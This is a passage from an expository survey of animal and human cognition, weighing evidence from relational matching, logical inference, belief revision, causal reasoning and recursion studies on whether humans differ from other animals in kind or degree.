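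Michael Tetzlaff and Peter Carruthers doubted that the limits were even similar. They argued that working out what someone believes means identifying a hidden cause of behaviour, which is a different task from comparing two relations. They thought humans had several new learning mechanisms. Penn and colleagues had described higher-order reasoning as necessary but not sufficient for the other abilities, so they can accept that language and the understanding of minds each also have specialised machinery. Their position would then combine two of the models, with one new capacity shared across many areas and several narrower ones that depend on it. It would still predict that an animal without the shared capacity will fail in all those areas, which Tetzlaff and Carruthers's view does not predict.

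Graeme Halford and colleagues agreed that relations are important but argued that the crucial step occurs in working memory, where a mind temporarily assigns items to slots and can quickly reassign them. They suggested a test in which an animal sees food go into one of two boxes, one above the other. An experimenter then moves both boxes elsewhere, so the animal has to remember that the food is in the upper box, for example, rather than remember the box's original location. Success would show that the animal can bind food to a position in a simple arrangement, but not that it can compare one relation with another.

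This proposal is close to LISA, which also binds roles to fillers in working memory. The important question is whether other animals lack this ability or just have less of it. If they have less, a larger working memory might allow a species to handle relations that its ancestors could not, which would be a threshold effect. Penn and colleagues doubt that greater capacity alone would be enough, because it proved so hard to make a neural network keep roles and fillers separate while also binding them. That is a weak reason, since a system that engineers find hard to design may still evolve or be learned easily. Holyoak later explored this possibility with language models.

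Drew Rendall and colleagues used latent semantic analysis as an example of what simpler processing can achieve. This computer technique records only which words occur in which contexts across a large body of text. By compressing those records, it can detect similarities in meaning that no single passage reveals. They suggested that a large brain might likewise use simple associations to develop something that functions as an understanding of other minds. The technique doesn't itself bind roles to fillers, so it doesn't solve the problem of John and Mary. But it shows that a system can learn indirect relations without a separate mechanism for them, which makes it harder to infer such a mechanism from human performance alone.

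## Do animals understand "same" and "different" as relations?

Experimenters testing whether an animal can compare one relation with another usually start with sameness, because they can show it with any two pictures and without words. In a same–different test, the animal sees several items at once and gives one response if they are the same and another if they are different. Relational match-to-sample is more demanding. An animal that sees AA must choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF must choose GH over JJ. The correct pair shares no item with the sample, so the animal can't succeed by looking for the same picture.

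The psychologist David Premack introduced the relational test in 1983. It is much harder than the ordinary matching that monkeys and pigeons learned, where A goes with A. Kroupin and Carey (2022), in *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning*, point out that honeybees and ten-month-old infants learn ordinary matching fairly quickly, while most animals fail the relational test even after tens of thousands of trials. In ordinary matching, the animal only has to remember the sample and then look for it. A chimpanzee does something similar whenever she recognises her baby, which requires no idea of sameness. In relational matching, the animal has to remember that the sample items were the same and then look for sameness in other items.

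### Which animals have passed?

Premack reported that only language-trained chimpanzees passed either test. One of them was Sarah, who had learned to communicate with plastic symbols, including ones for "same" and "different".

Parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons have since passed same–different tests with only two items. In *Same/different concept learning by primates and birds*, Wright, Kelly and Katz (2021) describe experiments that trained two primate and three bird species on eight pictures at first and gradually increased the set to 1,024. All five species eventually scored highly on pictures they had never seen. According to *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept*, nutcrackers and magpies, which belong to the crow family, partly learned the concept from the first eight pictures and outperformed monkeys and pigeons at that stage. If all these species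 learn in the same way, the difference in how many examples they need is one of degree.

Fewer animals have passed the relational test. Penn and colleagues list some chimpanzees that had used tokens as symbols, as well as three orangutans and a gorilla with no symbol training. Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson later gave the test to 29 baboons, which touched a pair of shapes on a screen and then chose between two new pairs. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think*, called the result an "incontrovertible yes" to the question of whether animals can perceive analogies without language. But only six of the 29 did better than chance, after 17,000 to 30,000 trials. Kroupin and Carey add that many animals trained this way fall back to chance when the pictures change, which suggests they had memorised some of the answers. A small minority of baboons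 and capuchin monkeys do succeed with entirely new pictures.

Humans need almost no training. Kroupin and Carey gave 601 American adults eight relational trials without telling them whether they were right. The adults chose the matching relation 96% of the time, and 82% made no mistakes. The gap between humans and baboons is very large, but if baboons entirely lack the mechanism that people use, the few that succeed with new pictures must be using a different one.

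### Could animals be judging variety?

Penn and colleagues think an animal could match a sample display of identical pictures to another such display without thinking about how the pictures are related. A display of identical pictures has less variety than a display of different ones, and an animal might notice this much as it notices that one group is bigger than another. It could then choose the display with little variety whenever the sample has little variety.

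Psychologists measure this variety with entropy, a quantity from information theory:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is each picture type's share of the display. You multiply each *p* by its base-2 logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign to get an answer in bits.

- If all 16 icons in a display are identical, there is only one type, with *p* = 1. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the entropy is 0 bits.
- If all 16 are different, each has *p* = 1/16. Since log₂ (1/16) = −4, the entropy is 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4 bits.
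- If there are only two icons and they are different, each has *p* = 1/2. Since log₂ (1/2) = −1, the entropy is 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 bit.

Cutting a display from 16 icons to two leaves the entropy of a "same" display at 0 but reduces that of a "different" display from 4 bits to 1. An animal that relies on variety should therefore have trouble only with the "different" displays, while one that understands difference as a relation should have no trouble with either.

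In *Discriminating the relation between relations* (2001), Fagot, Wasserman and Young taught two baboons and two humans to match displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. Both species could also match displays of new icons. When the sample was cut to two icons, the humans did about as well as before. The baboons stayed accurate on "same" trials but fell to chance on "different" trials, as the entropy account predicts. Fagot and colleagues concluded that detecting entropy may underlie judgements of same and different, but that humans may use additional processes.

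Two baboons are a small sample, but a study of six others points to the same conclusion. In *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)*, Wasserman, Fagot and Young (2001) showed them displays that mixed repeated and unrepeated icons. Entropy described the baboons' choices better than several other measures. Tests with blurred icons or jittered positions gave no sign that the baboons were relying on how orderly the display looked.

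Penn and colleagues use the same idea to explain why some species need more icons than others. Pigeons have passed the relational test with 16 icons in each sample, baboons with three or four, and apes with two. In terms of entropy, the pigeons could tell 0 bits from 4, the baboons 0 from about 1.6 or 2, and the apes 0 from 1. This would be a difference in degree between animals. Humans usually distinguish sharply between displays with no variety and displays with any, which Penn and colleagues attribute to a separate system that other animals lack. However, Shimada, Ohkita and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulties in the Learning of Same-Different Discrimination Using Multiple-Item Displays in Pigeons*, report that pigeons can have trouble with the task even when displays are larger.

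### Where do baboons draw the line?

Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, tested whether only humans make that sharp distinction. Eight baboons and eight humans learned to match displays of four shapes that were either all the same or all different. The experimenters then added some mixed samples, such as AAAB, but kept the same two choices, all-same (entropy of 0 bits) and all-different (2 bits). Rewards on mixed trials didn't depend on the choice, so the subjects couldn't learn a correct answer.

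AAAB has an entropy of 0.81 bits, which is closer to 0 than to 2. An animal that chooses the display with the closest entropy should therefore match it to "same". AABB is exactly halfway, so such an animal should have no preference.

| Sample | Entropy in bits | Choice with the closest entropy | Usual choice of baboons and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 0 | Same | Same |
| AAAB | 0.81 | Same | Different |
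| AABB | 1 | No preference | Different |
| AABC | 1.5 | Different | Different |
| ABCD | 2 | Different | Different |

Baboons and humans responded almost identically. Both were less consistent when there was less variety, and both were at chance on AAAB and BAAA, where the three identical shapes are next to one another.

So these baboons were not choosing the closest entropy. They could still have been using entropy if they treated anything noticeably above 0 bits as "different". But then their boundary between "same" and "different" would be in much the same place as humans', and Penn and colleagues could no longer cite a sharp boundary as evidence of a uniquely human system.

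Flemming and colleagues chose only baboons that had already passed the relational test with pairs, so the eight were not typical. That earlier training may also explain why they did better than the two baboons in 2001. The eight had learned to tell 0 bits of entropy from 1, whereas the two in 2001 had learned to tell 0 from 4. Humans vary too, and Flemming and colleagues mention a similar task in which up to 20% of people relied mainly on entropy.

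### Does sameness carry over to a new task?

We can apply the word "same" to colours, tunes or opinions. Penn and colleagues argue that other animals learn a separate discrimination for each task and don't see what the tasks have in common. Their most striking example is a study by Dalila Bovet and Jacques Vauclair, whose baboons had learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. The baboons then had to combine these skills, treating two foods as the same, even if they looked different, and a food and a non-food as different. They needed an average of 14,576 more trials to get 80% right on new pairs. By contrast, *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership* (2025) reports that young children can represent relations that depend on what kind of thing an object is.

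The baboons may have struggled partly because they had to work out what the experimenters wanted. Kroupin and Carey describe a same–different test in which 52% of college students failed to get 70% right in a block of trials, even after 48 training trials with feedback, though they surely knew what "same" meant. Still, confusion about the rules seems unlikely to account for more than 14,000 trials.

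A parrot called Alex is a better counterexample. He had learned the words "same" and "different", and words for material, colour and shape. When shown a pink plastic elephant and a brown plastic giraffe and asked "how same?", he could answer "material", even though he didn't know the word "plastic" or the names of the animals. Alex could evidently apply one idea of sameness to several properties. Overall variety doesn't easily explain this, because he had to say in which respect the objects were the same.

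### Sarah's analogies

Penn and colleagues also deny that matching one pair of identical shapes to another is a true analogy, because the two shapes in a pair play the same role, whereas a bird and its nest play different roles. The only evidence they find of an animal reasoning about different roles comes from the chimpanzee Sarah.

In 1981 Premack and two colleagues reported that the chimpanzee Sarah could solve two types of analogy. One type used geometric shapes: a large blue triangle is to a small blue triangle as a large yellow crescent is to a small yellow crescent. The other was about what objects are for: a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener.

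David Oden, Thompson and Premack retested Sarah on geometric analogies in 2001, using figures that varied in size, colour, shape and fill. They found that she tracked how many features changed within each pair. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill, because each involved two features. Oden and colleagues argued that she was still comparing relations. In a sense she was, since she compared the number of changes in one pair with the number in another. But by her rule, a pair that differs only in size matches a pair that differs only in colour, which isn't what we mean by an analogy.

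Counting changed features can't easily explain how Sarah matched padlocks with tin cans. However, Premack and his colleagues acknowledged that she could have solved one of the two experiments with everyday objects by attending to the objects' features. In the other, she saw pairs such as torn cloth with a needle and thread, and torn paper with tape, and only had to choose a token for "same" or "different". She already knew these objects well, and it is unclear what she had learned about them before the experiment. By 2008 nobody had repeated the result with Sarah or any other animal. The evidence against Penn and colleagues would be much stronger if other apes could do the same with objects whose uses they had only just learned.

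### Crows that matched relations without direct training

The baboons earned food for matching relations, so they had thousands of chances to find some way of solving the task. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem with two hooded crows. The crows first learned ordinary matching by colour, shape and number of items, and then matched by size without being taught to. They saw pairs of items only after this.

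Each session had 36 identity trials and 12 relational trials. On the identity trials, the correct pair repeated the relevant features of the sample, and the crows got food only if they chose it. On the relational trials, no such match was possible, and the crows got food whichever pair they chose. They took separate tests for size, shape and colour. In the first session of each, they chose the matching relation on 56 of 72 relational trials, or 78%, compared with 73% on identity trials. Being able to match the items themselves apparently did not help them. In *Analogical reasoning in amazons*, Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues reported similar success with parrots.

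Kroupin and Carey point out that the identity trials might have taught the birds something about relations, because a crow that matched AA with AA rather than BC got food for choosing a pair with the same relation as well as the same items. Psychologists call this technique progressive alignment, and it helps preschool children match relations. But the crows did equally well on both types of trial from the first session, so they may have been ready to match relations before the test began. In *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?*, Smirnova, Obozova and colleagues suggest that success may depend on the kind of ordinary matching the birds had learned earlier.

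The crows may still have been responding to variety, because telling 0 bits of entropy from 1 is enough to pass any test with pairs. Smirnova and colleagues warned against assuming that crows process the relations as humans do. But the crows had trained on matching individual properties, and the entropy account doesn't explain why they would so quickly start comparing the variety in pairs.

Kroupin and Carey conclude that at least some crows, parrots, monkeys and apes have the capacities they need for relational matching. They present this as evidence against Penn and colleagues, whom they interpret as saying that animals fail the test because they can't represent sameness abstractly. But Penn and colleagues had argued that animals can pass without representing sameness abstractly. Another species passing therefore won't refute them unless the experimenters can rule out that the animals are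 matching displays by how varied the items in each one are.

### How symbols and labels help

A symbol for sameness could make relational matching much easier. An animal comparing AA with BB and CD has six items to consider. If it labels the sample "same" and the choices "same" and "different", it has only three labels to compare, and the task becomes ordinary matching. This might explain why Sarah passed when chimpanzees without symbols failed. Thompson, Oden and Sarah Boysen found that other chimpanzees could pass after learning only symbols for "same" and "different", such as a heart shape for identical pairs.

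Words can have a similar effect on children. *You cannot find what you are not looking for* (Kroupin and Carey, 2022) describes two experiments by Christie and Gentner in which the sample was always an identical pair. Three-year-olds succeeded after practising using the words "same" and "different" to label cards. Children as young as two and a half succeeded when the experimenter called the sample a "Truffet" and asked which of the other cards was also a Truffet. But once these children had connected the word with identical pairs, they could look for a Truffet on every trial without comparing the cards with the sample.

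The labels may have given these children a new concept or drawn their attention to one they already had. *The role of language in forming the concepts same and different* (2026) reports that children who used relational language to explain their choices tended to do better on the relational test. Their explanations indicated whether they had the concept better than their age did. These findings fit either possibility, because children might learn the concept from the words or might be able to use the words because they already have the concept.

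Symbols don't always help. In *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization*, Reboul, Claidière and colleagues trained baboons to match by shape or colour, depending on which symbol they saw. In the first three of four experiments, the baboons showed no sign of applying the rules beyond combinations they had memorised.

If symbols made the difference for chimpanzees, then chimpanzees can use a symbol for sameness when humans provide one. They would differ from humans in not inventing such symbols themselves. That could still be a difference in kind, but it would lie in how minds acquire symbols rather than in whether they can use them to compare relations.

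### What is the subject looking for?

An animal or child may understand sameness and still fail the test because it looks for something else, such as a matching colour or a similar pointed shape. Kroupin and Carey call this a difference in inductive biases, the assumptions that lead someone to try one rule before another. They distinguish it from failing because one cannot form the concept, has too little memory or self-control to use it, or has not learned it yet.

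They tested this explanation with four groups of 24 four-year-olds. One group did the relational test without preparation and chose the matching relation 41% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and only one child in that group passed. The other groups first did eight trials of ordinary matching, and the experimenter explained any mistakes. Children who had matched cards by the number of shapes scored 64% on the relational test, and those who had matched shapes by size scored 66%. Children who had matched identical shapes scored 54%, which was not reliably better than guessing.

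None of these exercises involved matching one relation with another, and eight trials are very unlikely to have improved the children's memory or given them a new concept. So some of them must already have had the concept but not thought of using it. Matching by number or size may have helped by discouraging them from relying on shape and colour, whereas matching identical shapes let them keep doing so. Number and size exercises also made adults, who obviously know what "same" means, more likely to choose relational matches in a modified test where they could instead choose a partial match between objects.

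Most of the children still failed the relational test. Seven of the 24 who had practised with number passed, as did five of the 24 who had practised with size. Many of the others may have lacked the concept, or they may have needed a stronger hint. American children learn the words "same" and "different" between three and four, so many of these children probably had an advantage over animals without symbols. The experiment shows that failing the test doesn't prove that a child lacks the concept. This gives us reason to doubt the same inference about animals, but it isn't direct evidence that the animals that fail have the concept.

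Much younger children can tell the two relations apart in an easier task. Caren Walker and Alison Gopnik showed toddlers a box that lit up when two identical objects were on top of it, but not when the objects were different. After two demonstrations, children as young as 18 months chose a new identical pair to turn it on. Others learned to choose pairs of different objects. They might have done this without a general concept of sameness, for instance by comparing each pair with a remembered pair of matching cups. Relational match-to-sample would be much harder to solve that way, because the child would have to keep the cups in mind along with all the pairs on the cards. Between infancy and school age, children may therefore learn a more convenient way to represent sameness, as well as when to look for it.

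Kroupin and Carey suggest repeating the bird experiments without the identity trials. If crows could still match relations after learning only ordinary matching, experimenters could vary that earlier training to find out whether it gives crows the concept or just prompts them to use it.

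## Can apes reason logically and find hidden causes?

Whether an argument is valid depends on how its parts are connected, not on what they are about. The simplest argument psychologists have tested on apes is the disjunctive syllogism: A or B; not A; so B. If your keys are in your coat or your bag, and they aren't in the coat, they must be in the bag. Penn and colleagues found no evidence that animals have a general ability to make such inferences, whatever the subject. Experimenters can't present arguments to apes in words, so they test them on one subject apes care about, the location of food.

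### Why two cups are not enough

In 2004 the psychologist Josep Call hid food under one of two cups and then showed great apes that the other cup was empty. The apes tended to choose the cup with the food. Dogs, pigs, goats and parrots have also passed versions of this test. But an animal can do just as well without making an inference, by avoiding any cup it has seen is empty.

Call tested this explanation in 2022 with three cups. He hid food under one of two cups behind a barrier while the third stayed in view. When he then removed the empty cup from the pair, the apes preferred the remaining cup of the pair to the third cup. When he removed the cup with the food, they had no preference. They couldn't have been avoiding an empty cup, because neither remaining cup had been shown to be empty.

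An ape could also pass without using the syllogism. As Jones and Call (2025) explain in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, the psychologists Leahy and Carey suggested that animals and very young children imagine only one possibility and treat it as a fact. An ape might guess that the food is on the left, see that it isn't, and guess again, without ever thinking "left or right". An ape that thinks this way would also be less able to prepare for alternative outcomes.

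### Four cups

Shilpa Mody and Carey designed a test that separates these explanations. An experimenter hides one sticker under one of two cups and another sticker under one of a second pair, then shows the child that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must have a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has a 50% chance of having one.

| What the subject does | How often it chooses the cup beside the empty one |
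|---|---|
| Avoids the empty cup and picks any other | One time in three |
| Guesses one cup in each pair, corrects a wrong guess, then picks either guess | Half the time |
| Works out which cup must have the sticker | Every time |

Three-year-olds chose the certain cup more often than chance, but younger children did not. A later version included trials in which the experimenter removed a cup with a sticker under it. The cup beside it must then be empty, so the child should switch to the other pair. Children don't do this reliably until they are five.

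Engelmann and colleagues gave both kinds of trial to chimpanzees in 2023. After seeing an empty cup, the chimpanzees chose the certain cup only 48% of the time. After seeing a cup with food, they switched pairs 85% of the time, compared with 67% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees adjust the odds but give no special weight to certainty. Leahy and Carey's account fits the results about as well. An ape that made one guess about each pair would choose the certain cup half the time, and once it saw the food leave one pair, it would have only its guess about the other pair to follow.

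Jones and Call tested 19 apes at Twycross Zoo in England: eight bonobos, six chimpanzees, three gorillas and two orangutans. In one version of the test, the experimenter removed the first cup. In the other, which Ferrigno and colleagues had used with baboons, the ape itself chose the first cup and then chose again.

As a group, the apes switched pairs more often when the first cup had food, as they should, but the effect was small. When the experimenter removed the cup, they switched 69% of the time after a cup with food and 60% of the time after an empty one. In an earlier study, children aged two and a half switched only 28% of the time after an empty cup. The chimpanzees in the group showed no reliable effect.

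One five-year-old orangutan did much better. When she chose the first cup herself, she switched pairs on 89% of trials after finding food and on only 8% after finding nothing. She did this from the first session, so she probably didn't learn it during the test. A gorilla also did well, but he improved gradually, as if he were learning a rule. When the experimenter removed the first cup instead, neither ape's choices depended reliably on its contents. The logic is the same in both versions, so this result is odd if the apes understood it.

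### What happened with the controls

The orangutan could have succeeded by following a simple rule of switching pairs after finding food and staying after finding nothing. Jones and Call therefore ran a second experiment, in which they sometimes hid both pieces of food under the same pair. On these control trials, an ape should stay after finding food and switch after finding nothing. They tested nine apes that had beaten chance in at least one part of the first experiment and six chimpanzees from Edinburgh Zoo that had not taken part in it.

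The apes responded differently to the two ways of hiding the food, so they weren't all just following the rule. But on the standard trials, what they saw under the first cup no longer reliably affected whether they switched. The Edinburgh chimpanzees switched only about a quarter of the time after seeing food under the first cup, when they should always have switched. On control trials, the successful orangutan made some of the mistakes that the rule would produce.

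This is weak evidence that apes can't reason logically, because the control trials were hard for other reasons. When an ape chose first on a control trial, it only had to remember which pair had food, yet about 20% of these first choices were from the empty pair. An ape that loses track of the food will fail even if it can reason logically. Each version also had only six standard trials. However, the experiment was also meant to confirm the orangutan's success and did not do so.

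Chimpanzees do better when they have less to remember. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose one of two cups, then showed them what was under the other and took it away. The chimpanzees could keep their cup or swap it for a visible piece of food half the size of the hidden one. They swapped more often when the other cup had contained the food, so their own was empty. An ape could also do this by correcting a single guess. But in another experiment, the chimpanzees chose whether to swap before learning anything about the other cup, and they swapped more often if they hadn't seen where the food went. That suggests they knew their guess might be wrong, contrary to Leahy and Carey's account.

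A chimpanzee called Sherman also seemed to recognise when he could be certain where food was. In *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools*, three chimpanzees could use a tool to inspect containers before choosing one. Sherman used the tool less when he had seen four empty containers and could work out where the food was than when he had seen only one. The other two chimpanzees didn't show this pattern.

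If apes had the right mechanism but too little memory for the harder task, we would expect them to succeed with two cups and fail with four. However, infants can keep track of small sets of objects and still fail with four cups, so memory is unlikely to fully explain their failure. Even if apes can make this inference about food, nobody has shown that they can apply the same form of reasoning to something else, which is the ability Penn and colleagues had in mind.

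### Can chimpanzees change their minds for a reason?

In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf, Engelmann and colleagues published five experiments in *Science* on how chimpanzees respond to conflicting evidence. They worked at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda with 15 to 23 animals at a time. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, gives figures for the main results.

In the first two experiments, 15 chimpanzees had to find food in one of two places. They saw or heard evidence for one place and chose, then got evidence for the other place and chose again. For example, seeing food through a window was strong evidence, while hearing something rattle in a shaken box was weak. The chimpanzees were more likely to change their choice when the weak evidence came first. If the order made no difference, results this clear would occur less than one time in a thousand in either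 experiment.

An animal could do this by following whichever cue is stronger. The third experiment, described in Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, tested whether chimpanzees also remembered the weaker cue. They saw one box with strong evidence, one with weak evidence and one with none. When the experimenter removed the box with strong evidence, the chimpanzees usually chose the one with weak evidence. They had evidently kept track of the weaker cue, but an animal that gave each box a score would make the same choice.

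In the fourth experiment, the chimpanzees received an extra piece of weak evidence. They heard either the experimenter shake the same box again or a second piece of food drop into it. They changed their minds more often after hearing the food drop. Engelmann takes this as a sign that they distinguish new information from repetition. But the sound of food dropping might be a better cue than another rattle, or the chimpanzees might have found the box more attractive because it seemed to contain more food.

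The fifth experiment is harder to explain in this way. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, had already argued that philosophers should look for this kind of result. They distinguish responding to evidence from reflecting on it. A gazelle that stops drinking when it hears a rustle is responding to evidence of danger, but it needn't think about how good the evidence is. An undermining defeater is information that weakens the evidence for a belief without being evidence for the opposite. If you learn that a thermometer is broken, you should stop trusting its reading, but you haven't learned that the reading is wrong. Melis and Monsó think responding properly to some of these defeaters requires treating a piece of information as evidence and judging it misleading.

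An experiment with twenty-two chimpanzees tested whether they would change their choice when new information undermined the evidence for it. On some trials, they heard a box rattle and chose it, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. On other trials, they saw what looked like food through blurry glass, then found either that it was a picture of an apple on a screen or that the screen was transparent and had no picture on it. The chimpanzees switched to the other box more often when the new information undermined the old. A result this clear would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, and the effect did not differ reliably between sights and sounds.

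The comparison between the stone and the leaf is the most informative part. Neither is food, so an animal merely put off by seeing something inedible should have switched equally often for both. To respond to them differently, the chimpanzees had to connect the stone with the noise they had heard earlier. A fixed weighting of cues can't explain that, because the rattle was the same in both cases.

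But the chimpanzees may not have been thinking about their reasons. A chimpanzee could think "the stone made that noise" and stop expecting food in the box, without having a thought about its own beliefs, such as "my evidence was bad". Popular Science reports that Schleihauf and colleagues also used computer models to check that the choices matched rational strategies, but a model can predict an animal's choices without showing what the animal was thinking. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, said he was agnostic about the content of the apes' reflection and suggested that they might think mainly in pictures.

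Better evidence of reflection comes from cases where animals check their choices. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues let apes choose between two boxes, then showed them a second view through a lens that made the food look larger or smaller. When the two views conflicted, the apes were more likely to look in from above before making a final choice, and they looked first in the box they had originally preferred. This suggests that they noticed the conflict and still took their earlier view seriously. But Melis and Monsó think an ape could behave this way without thinking about the evidence itself.

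### Do apes understand why things happen?

If the chimpanzees knew that a stone could rattle and a leaf could not, they were reasoning about a physical cause. Many psychologists have doubted that apes can reason much about such causes. In his early experiments on chimpanzees, Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana from the ceiling and left boxes for them to stack. Sultan, his best problem-solver, held a second box beside the first and then in the air diagonally above it, instead of putting it on top. Köhler concluded that there was "practically no statics" in the chimpanzee, meaning it had almost no grasp of how objects support one another. In *Events and Causal Mappings Modeled in Conceptual Spaces*, Gärdenfors (2020) infers that apes have little understanding of how gravity affects anything except their own bodies.

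Povinelli made the stronger claim that only humans explain events by causes that nobody can observe, such as gravity and force. He and Penn connected this with their view that only humans can reason about higher-order relations. A falling apple and a collapsing stack of boxes look different, and we have to see them as examples of the same thing before we can attribute both to gravity. Povinelli thinks apes learn only about the visible patterns. He says much the same about mental states, which are also unobservable.

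These two kinds of understanding are hard to tell apart. In a trap-tube test, an animal has to push or pull food out of a horizontal tube without letting it fall through a hole in the floor. An animal that succeeds may understand that unsupported objects fall, or it may just have learned to move food away from the hole. Experimenters therefore change the apparatus. A near transfer might use a tube of a different colour, where a simple habit could still work. A far transfer might replace the tube with a table that has a gap in it, so that the animal can rely less on appearance. Even then, an animal could succeed by knowing that unsupported objects fall, without any idea of a force that pulls them down.

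Schubiger, Fichtel and Mulcahy (2026) used a long series of changes to a task and report evidence that orangutans and chimpanzees can infer the state of a hidden breadstick. They covered the middles of two breadsticks, one intact and one broken, and left the ends sticking out. When one end of the intact breadstick is slid, the other end moves too, while the other end of the broken one stays still. At first, only one of 12 apes reliably used this clue to choose the intact breadstick.

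After several more experiments, including one in which the apes saw how the breadsticks moved, the experimenters gave a new clue by briefly taking out the middle piece of a broken breadstick and putting it back. All eight apes still taking part chose the intact one more often than chance, but they might simply have avoided the cover where they had seen the loose piece. In the final experiment, the loose piece was under the same cover as the intact breadstick, and the experimenter pushed one end of the other breadstick in and out to show that it was broken. Four of seven apes chose correctly on 81% to 97% of trials, and all four were right the first time.

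Schubiger and colleagues suggest that these four apes worked out which breadstick was broken. But in some trials of an earlier experiment, the experimenter pushed only the broken breadstick, and the apes got food only for choosing the intact one. They might have learned to avoid whichever breadstick she pushed. Three of the four had already passed that test, so the final result is weaker evidence of far transfer than it looks.

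### Hidden causes and unobservable causes

Gärdenfors (2021), in *Causal Reasoning and Event Cognition as Evolutionary Determinants of Language Structure*, argues that reasoning from lifeless traces to absent causes currently seems unique to humans. He cites vervet monkeys, which give alarm calls when they see a predator but ignore a snake's trail or a carcass that a leopard has left in a tree. He also describes an experiment by Civelek and colleagues in which a reward fell through an opaque forked tube into one of two cups, and a sound indicated which cup. Four-year-olds did better when the sound came after the drop, as if the reward had caused it, than when it came before. Chimpanzees did no better than chance either way.

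Three-year-olds also failed the forked-tube test. Yet even six-month-old babies respond differently when one object seems to knock another into motion than when the second moves only after a delay, so a subject can fail the test and still have some sense of physical causes. Apes have also followed a trail of yoghurt to a hidden leaking cup. Gärdenfors points out that they ignored the trail when it didn't match the food they were looking for, and treats this as a limitation. It could equally be a sign that they understood where the trail came from, since a trail of one food is poor evidence of another.

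Together with the stone and the leaf, the yoghurt trail is good evidence that apes can reason from effects to at least some hidden causes, but it is much weaker evidence against Povinelli's claim. Unlike gravity, a stone hidden in a box can be seen once the experimenter takes it out, and an ape can presumably imagine it before then. To test his claim, experimenters need causes that apes can't picture, such as the difference in weight between two objects that look the same. Even then, an ape that has handled both might simply remember how each one felt.

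## Do only humans build nested structures?

In 2002, six years before Penn and colleagues published *Darwin's mistake*, Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested that recursion, which means applying an operation to its own output, was the uniquely human part of language. Other researchers later extended the idea to the rest of human thought, which made recursion a rival candidate for the one new capacity behind the human advantage.

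### Sentences inside sentences

English speakers can put "the cat chased" inside "the mouse ran" to make "The mouse the cat chased ran." Inserting "the dog bit" after "the cat" gives "The mouse the cat the dog bit chased ran", which is grammatical but very hard to follow. Linguists call this centre-embedding because each new clause goes in the middle, separating a subject from its verb. A listener has to remember "the mouse" until "ran", and match the last subject with the first verb.

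Brackets are nested when one pair opens and closes inside another, as in ( [ ] ). In ( [ ) ] the pairs cross, and in ( ) [ ] they are side by side.

Some recursion adds new material at the end of a phrase rather than in the middle. *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* gives the example of "the dog on the sidewalk near the tree by the house". Adding phrases this way makes a sentence only slightly harder to understand, while centre-embedding makes it much harder.

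Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch separated recursion from the other abilities language needs, such as memory and hearing, which animals may share. Their proposal explains how people can make an unlimited number of sentences from a limited vocabulary. According to *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, almost all languages have recursion, though linguists dispute whether every language does. A language without recursion wouldn't refute the proposal, because its speakers might be capable of recursion but not use it in their grammar.

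### Mental programs

In *Symbols and mental programs* (2022), Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues argued that the human advantage goes well beyond language. They think only humans attach symbols to their experiences and combine the symbols into short mental programs, which can contain other programs. For example, a program might use a "repeat" instruction:

- Repeat4(A) produces AAAA.
- Repeat2[Repeat2(A) Repeat2(B)] produces AABBAABB.

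The second program is recursive because one "repeat" works on the output of two others. Someone who notices this pattern has less to remember than someone who memorises eight separate items. An irregular sequence such as ABBBABAA has no program that short. Dehaene and colleagues call the length of a sequence's shortest program its minimum description length, and they predict that the greater this length, the harder humans will find the sequence to remember.

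*The language of geometry* describes experiments with sequences of eight locations on an octagon. People made errors more than half the time when the locations followed no pattern, but did much better when the path traced zigzags or squares. Preschoolers and Munduruku adults in the Amazon, who had little schooling, also used such patterns to predict the next location.

Macaques couldn't memorise eight locations, and took thousands of trials to learn to repeat four. Humans of all ages found four locations easiest when they were next to one another around a circle, but the monkeys did no better with this pattern than with any other. A small memory doesn't fully explain this difference, because a monkey struggling to remember four locations would have benefited from the pattern if it had noticed it.

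Dehaene and colleagues disagree that language is the source of these abilities. The octagon patterns activated brain areas involved in arithmetic but not the main language areas, and some people who have lost grammar through brain damage can still do algebra. The researchers conclude that humans have several mental languages, including separate ones for speech, music and mathematics. These could count as one new capacity or several, depending on whether a single evolutionary change made the brain circuits for all of them recursive.

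### Testing monkeys and crows with brackets

Fitch and Hauser tested humans and tamarin monkeys with sequences in which several syllables of one type came before the same number of another type. The humans could tell these from other sequences, but the tamarins could not. However, the syllables weren't matched in pairs, so people could have succeeded by counting or by listening for the switch between types. In later experiments with matched pairs, people didn't notice when the pairs were in the wrong order, so they probably hadn't used recursion in the original experiment.

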